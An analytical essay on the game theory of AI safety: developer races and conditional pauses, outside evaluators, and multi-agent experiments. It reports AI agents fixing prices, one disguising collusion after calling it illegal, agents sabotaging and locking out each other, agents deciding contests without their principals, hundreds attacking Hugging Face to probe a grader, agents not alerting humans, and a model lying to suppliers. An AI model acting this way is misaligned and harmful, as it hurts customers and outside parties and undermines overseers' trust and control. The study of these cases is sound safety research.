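A model that knows the rules can still lose track of who is ahead. Showing it a verified calculation raised its accuracy from 52% to 76%. In a separate test of behaviour, a card showing each move's immediate consequences raised the share of unsafe moves from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlapped.

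Pham and colleagues reported this check for Qwen but not for the seven models they compared with people, which is a serious gap. Those models may have understood the race better than Qwen did, but we can't tell from the results whether a given move was a deliberate risk or a mistake in keeping track of the race.

The next table gives the percentage of unsafe moves at each maximum risk for five of the seven. The last column is a theoretical prediction based on selection among four simple strategies, such as always playing safe or copying the opponent.

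| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano | Prediction from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 12.3 | 99.2 |
| 60% | 70.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 49.6 | 15.1 | 98.0 |
| 90% | 62.6 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 14.5 | 1.9 |

GPT-5-nano mostly played safe regardless of the risk, much as several models in the collective-risk games contributed their usual share at every level of risk. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but far less than the theory predicts. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

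People averaged 56% unsafe moves over the first five rounds, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 54%. But people varied much more than copies of most models did. The researchers sorted human play into four broad patterns and found that 39% of people were cautious starters, while 50% started aggressively or reciprocated. GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter 99% of the time, and the three Gemini models were cautious starters at most 2% of the time.

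The models also differed in what predicted their unsafe play. The opponent's last move was the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people, but it hardly helped to predict unsafe play by GPT-5-nano. A model whose play depends little on its rival's last move won't reciprocate safe play or retaliate against unsafe play.

Changing the prompt's description of the player's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used such a model to advise on its safety decisions could therefore get very different advice by changing a sentence in the prompt.

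A setback in these races hurts only the winner, whereas the main concern about AI disasters is that they could harm others too. The results therefore show how models trade their own risk against speed, but not whether they would hold back to protect anyone else.

### Making restraint depend on rivals

Developers have built similar conditions into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. Anthropic originally pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

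A lead makes slowing down less risky. In the earlier example, the careful developer could cut its own risk to 1% without raising the overall risk, as long as its chance of winning stayed above about 39%. A developer far ahead could slow down a good deal before its chance of winning fell that low.

But in a close race, no developer has a significant lead, so none would have to pause under such a rule. Armstrong and colleagues derived a similar result for races where capabilities are public, in which the winner takes the fewest precautions when its lead is narrowest. The rule keeps a careful developer from losing a close race to a careless rival by pausing, but it also removes the commitment when competition creates the most danger.

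OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also made its safeguards conditional. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its requirements, but it would have to say so publicly and remain more protective than that developer.

The last requirement limits a downward spiral in which two developers keep lowering their safeguards to match each other. They can't do this if each has to stay more protective than the other. But the clause still lets one company's careless release weaken another's safeguards, and comparing safeguards requires information that rivals usually keep private.

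### A pledge to let evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

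According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too. Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House document in which they promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

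Admitting evaluators is a promising first step because it slows a developer much less than a pause would. If a rival later promises to slow down, the evaluators could also check whether it does. Conditional restraint requires this information because a developer that pauses only when its rivals do must know whether they have paused.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic were already commercial partners, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties. In October, Anthropic also reached an agreement with METR, a non-profit that studies AI risks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR staff would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.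 The agreement excluded user data, legal information and details of model architecture. Anthropic could request redactions in set categories but couldn't block publication.

Those terms may have taken some negotiation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve entire reports.

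OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests of model behaviour after training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

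These assessors got access that outsiders rarely have, including to unreleased models. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research said it would send six people for four months and could publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

But the assessors had much less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's staff had to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee OpenAI hadn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that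 it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. By the end of November, both companies had therefore admitted outside evaluators, but OpenAI had not matched the access it promised.

It's also hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI's response. The companies were under pressure after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme supported its White House commitments. OpenAI might have agreed to something similar without Anthropic's pledge.

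### Slowing down without agreement

On 30 November, Amodei announced two steps that could affect Anthropic's speed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

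Anthropic was willing to adopt a 14-day waiting period alone, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended the whole industry adopt together. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days so short as to be nearly pointless and argues that developers should stop.

The case for continuing cautiously rather than pausing is that a company that pauses for long could lose its lead to less careful ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He prefers a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that safer practices are possible and gives others a commercial reason to adopt them. For instance, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice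 to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

If that works, a leading company can make restraint a complement. But leading also speeds up the race, as Amodei acknowledges. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that even if other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, Anthropic also encourages them to race towards more powerful AI. In terms of the earlier example, a company that influences its rival's safety may still raise the overall risk if its own progress makes both developers cut corners.

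If every developer promises to pause once the others have, they can all keep their word without anyone ever pausing, just as agents that all insist on pledging last never pledge. Outsiders also can't tell a developer that would reciprocate from one that never intended to. For a pause to begin, one developer has to go first or all of them have to start at the same time.

To start restraint together, developers need an agreement they can check and enforce, like the contracts discussed earlier. In the United States, they may need government help to make one. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested limited exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and warned that an international agreement would have to deal with secret violations.

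Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he saw AI as a contest to win, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Even if the American companies agreed among themselves, each could still cite a foreign rival as its reason not to slow down.

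## Refusal and reciprocity when the joint action is harmful

Sellers that agree to keep prices high cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Reciprocity can sustain such a cartel just as it can sustain contributions to a public good, because the folk theorem concerns only the players' payoffs. A member that defects from a cartel may benefit outsiders.

### A cartel held together by retaliation

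*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same street and could email one another. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 saw its water sales fall to zero overnight and later matched the lower price.

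Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each makes a profit of $65 a day. A seller that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 300 bottles and makes $192 that day. If the other two then sell at cost forever, nobody makes a profit afterwards. Keeping to the agreement is therefore worthwhile if 65/(1 − δ) is at least 192, which requires δ to be at least about 0.66. With eight sellers, each gets a smaller share of the profit, so δ must be at least 0.87.

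Quick responses make a cartel more stable. If rivals can see a price cut and match it before anyone buys, the seller that made the cut earns $64 instead of $65. A public price list can then replace an agreement, so the sellers don't need to talk.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same. How far prices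 stayed above cost would be better evidence, but the post doesn't give that figure.

### How often models fix prices

According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulation runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In five other runs, where both models competed with GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted these proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

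In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Stating the rule was therefore poor evidence that the model would follow it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against other models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The two models faced different competitors, but the repeated rejections suggest that Opus 5.5 didn't merely lack the opportunity to collude.

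Training may explain some of these differences. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced the cartels formed by earlier Claude models to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. Anderson says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, but the 4 cartels in 12 runs suggest that it only became less common. Still, a developer that trains an agent not to be exploited should check whether the agent has also become more willing to exploit others.

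Models that form cartels sometimes break them. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Customers gain little from a single one-cent price cut, but more if it starts a price war.

### Agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested agents whose orders could not all be carried out. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for up to four hours.

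With all the models, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, for example by locking accounts. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents agreed to, though in some episodes one agent first locked the others out and later reversed it. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

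In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their assigned job. One agent looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. These contests ended the fighting, but the people who had instructed the losing agents had no say in them.

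### What one refusal can prevent

When an agent refuses to join in something harmful, the effect depends on how many participants the harm requires. Suppose each of 100 agents refuses 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that they all refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so if any one of them can do the harm alone, it occurs with probability of about 63%. To keep that probability below 5%, each agent would have to refuse about 99.95% of the time.

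If a harmful action requires all 100 agents to take part, one refusal stops it. A price cartel is close to this case, because customers can buy from a single seller that stays out and keeps its prices low.

The next table also shows what happens if the agents are identical copies that always make the same choice.

| Participants the harm needs | Chance of harm, independent agents | Chance of harm, identical copies |
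|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 100 | 63% | 1% |
| At least 3 | 8% | 1% |
| At least 5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| All 100 | Practically zero | 1% |

With these numbers, copies make harm less likely if the harm needs four participants or fewer, and more likely if it needs five or more. When copies take part, all 100 do, so the harm may also be greater.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their shared code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and use different models.

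Refusal rates from tests need careful interpretation, because a model that refuses 99% of the time may fail at random, or it may always refuse in most situations and never in a few. In the second case, every copy that meets one of those few situations will take part in the harmful action, so adding more copies won't provide a safeguard.

### What one report can prevent

If one report to a human is enough to stop the harm, a single reporter can protect everyone, even if every other agent takes part. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5% chance of reporting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 99.4%. If they are copies that always choose alike, the chance stays at 5%.

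The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of 100 independent agents mistakes a harmless project for a harmful one 1% of the time, 63% of harmless projects will draw at least one report. If every report cancelled a project, few large projects would survive, so a report has to lead to a check by someone who can tell harmful projects from harmless ones.

Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. In the vending simulation that Сизов describes, agents could write to a "management" that acknowledged every report but never intervened. Opus 5 decided not to report GPT-5.6 Sol for undercutting it, reasoning that this was competition rather than fraud, but GPT-5.6 Sol reported Opus 5 for matching its price and requested a penalty. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) mentions another case, in which 100 agents worked together on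 mathematical proofs. Some complained about fraudulent proofs, but no one monitored the complaints during the run, and the fraud continued.

Telling the other agents is a poor substitute for telling a human. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that knows why a plan is harmful may therefore fail to mention it or fail to convince the rest.

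### Abstaining from the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another during cybersecurity tests began exchanging messages. Drawing on a review by METR and Redwood Research, Graber (2026) reports in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face. The attack went ahead even though more than 500 agents did not take part.

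Many of these 500 agents may never have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, so fewer than 54 of those that abstained had been there that long. The rest arrived less than four hours before the attack or after it began, and some may have stopped running before they could join. Casheekar and Tangirala note that some agents did decline, but in the transcripts it reviewed, METR found none that tried to alert a human.

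Reporting the attack might have done more than abstaining did. Agents on the board could see others planning the attack, whereas OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Someone would still have had to read the report, and Anderson points out that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring systems for these tests.

Anderson also suggests that the agents that found the board may have stayed silent because they were unusually willing to go along with the others. Agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If this is right, these witnesses gave much less protection than the same number of agents chosen at random would have.

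It's unclear whether more refusals would have discouraged the agents that attacked. Some agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing it, and Anderson takes this as a sign that the behaviour spread from agent to agent. Graber argues that the record can be explained without such influence. A dozen or so agents shared their discoveries on the board, which could have made attacking seem worthwhile to hundreds of others at once. In that case, a refusal by an ordinary participant would have changed little, while refusals by those dozen agents could have changed a lot.

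### Teaching a silent team to report

Developers can try to make it unprofitable for agents to stay silent about unsafe tasks. Casheekar and Tangirala study a team that earns a shared reward for completed tasks, including unsafe ones, and has learned not to report the unsafe ones. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it. Random audits then begin, with fines for agents caught staying silent.

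Suppose each unsafe task has four witnesses. Completing it earns the team 1 point, but if all four stay silent, their expected fines total 1.5 points. The team therefore does better if everyone reports, averaging 0 points per task instead of −0.5.

But ordinary training may never teach the team to report. If each witness starts to report 10% of the time, independently of the others, the team avoids a tenth of the fines and saves 0.15 points on average. However, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four reports, which loses the team 0.34 points on average. The team's score falls, so training pushes the agents back towards silence. Training increases reporting only if each witness already reports more than about 28% of the time.

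Copies that make a single joint choice don't have this problem. If all four report together 10% of the time, the team loses 0.10 points and saves 0.15, so training encourages more reporting from the start.

Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with small neural networks. They counted a run as a success if the agents completed less than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones. When all the agents used the same network but made independent choices, none of 48 runs succeeded. When they made one joint choice, all 48 succeeded, although choosing jointly also changed how the networks explored during training.

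Agents that witness the same task can instead learn separately, so that one can start reporting without the others. This cut the share of unsafe tasks completed by about 34 percentage points compared with a random grouping under the same audits, but only 9 of 48 runs met both targets. The model also assumes that an auditor can always tell whether an agent stayed silent about unsafe work, which would be harder with real agents. Still, it shows that a fine may be too small for agents to learn to report, even if it is large enough to make reporting the best policy.

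### Making an attack pointless

Graber looks for conditions under which agents would have no reason to attack, whatever they were trained to want. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could already produce answers to their tests, but they believed the grader would check how they got them. Many joined the attack to learn more about the grader. The grader didn't check this, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

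In the model, π is how likely the agents think the check is. Attacking can be worthwhile only if

π > η/(η + ψ + c).

Here η is the hazard the agents see in attacking, ψ is how far one attacker can alter the record of how it got its answer, and c is how far the group can. Below this threshold, the only equilibrium is that nobody attacks.

For example, if η = 1 and ψ + c = 3, agents attack only if they think a check is more than 25% likely. Tripling the hazard raises the threshold to 50%. If neither one attacker nor the group can alter the record, the threshold is 100%, so even agents certain of a check gain nothing by attacking. A developer that announces stricter checks without protecting the record could therefore make an attack more attractive, because the announcement raises π but not the threshold.

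The threshold doesn't depend on how much agents care about the group, but the developer still needs to know how they perceive the hazard and the grader. Graber also refined the model to fit an incident that had already happened. The model describes the several hundred agents that responded to the discoveries but can't explain the few that made them.

### Limits that don't depend on others

A conditional cooperator withholds help from a partner that defects, which gives the partner a reason to change. An agent that harms outsiders because its partners do gives those partners no such reason. The outsiders bear the loss, though they broke no agreement, and the partners may even gain. The usual reason for making contributions to a joint project conditional therefore does not apply to limits on harm.

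Conditional limits are also easy to remove. An agent that refrains from a harmful action only while others refrain will join in once they start, or once somebody falsely claims that they have. Suppose each of 100 agents joins a harmful action once a certain number of others have joined, and this number is different for each agent, from 0 to 99. The first agent starts unprompted, the second follows it, and eventually all 100 take part. If the second agent instead refuses unconditionally, the first remains alone, because the third won't join until two others have. If only the agent that would have joined 51st refuses unconditionally, the action stops at 50 participants.

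But a lone refusal may change nothing. Suppose any one of 100 agents can do the harm alone. If each of the other 99 independently refuses 99% of the time, they all refuse 37% of the time, and only then does the remaining agent's choice decide the outcome. If each refuses only 90% of the time, that agent's choice matters about 0.003% of the time. If outsiders would lose 1,000 points from the harm and the agent would gain 1 point by joining, refusing prevents an expected loss of 370 points in the first case and only 0.03 in the second. An agent that counts only the consequences of that one choice would refuse in the first case and join in the second.

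This objection is weaker when each participant adds to the harm, because a refusal prevents at least that agent's share. It is also weaker when a developer sets one policy for all 100 agents, because a policy of refusing removes every participant at once, even if one agent's refusal would make no difference. An agent that refuses can also report the joint action, which may stop the others.

If none of this applies, the case for refusing has to rest on something other than the outcome. Many people think doing harm is wrong even if someone else would have done it. Those who judge acts only by their results will disagree, but they may still want agents to follow a firm rule, because an agent can be mistaken or misled about whether refusing would change the outcome.

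A firm rule of refusing harmful work will sometimes make outcomes worse, because an agent may be right that it would do the work more carefully than its replacement, much as a careful developer may be right not to pause alone. Mistaken refusals can also stop legitimate projects. If a project needs all 100 of its agents and each independently refuses by mistake 1% of the time, the project fails 63% of the time. This favours limiting firm rules to harms that agents can recognise reliably.

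An agent that refuses one kind of harm may still commit another. Opus 5.5 rejected every opportunity to fix prices, but Andon Labs found that it lied to suppliers. It once told a new supplier that its previous supplier's prices were about a fifth lower than they really were.
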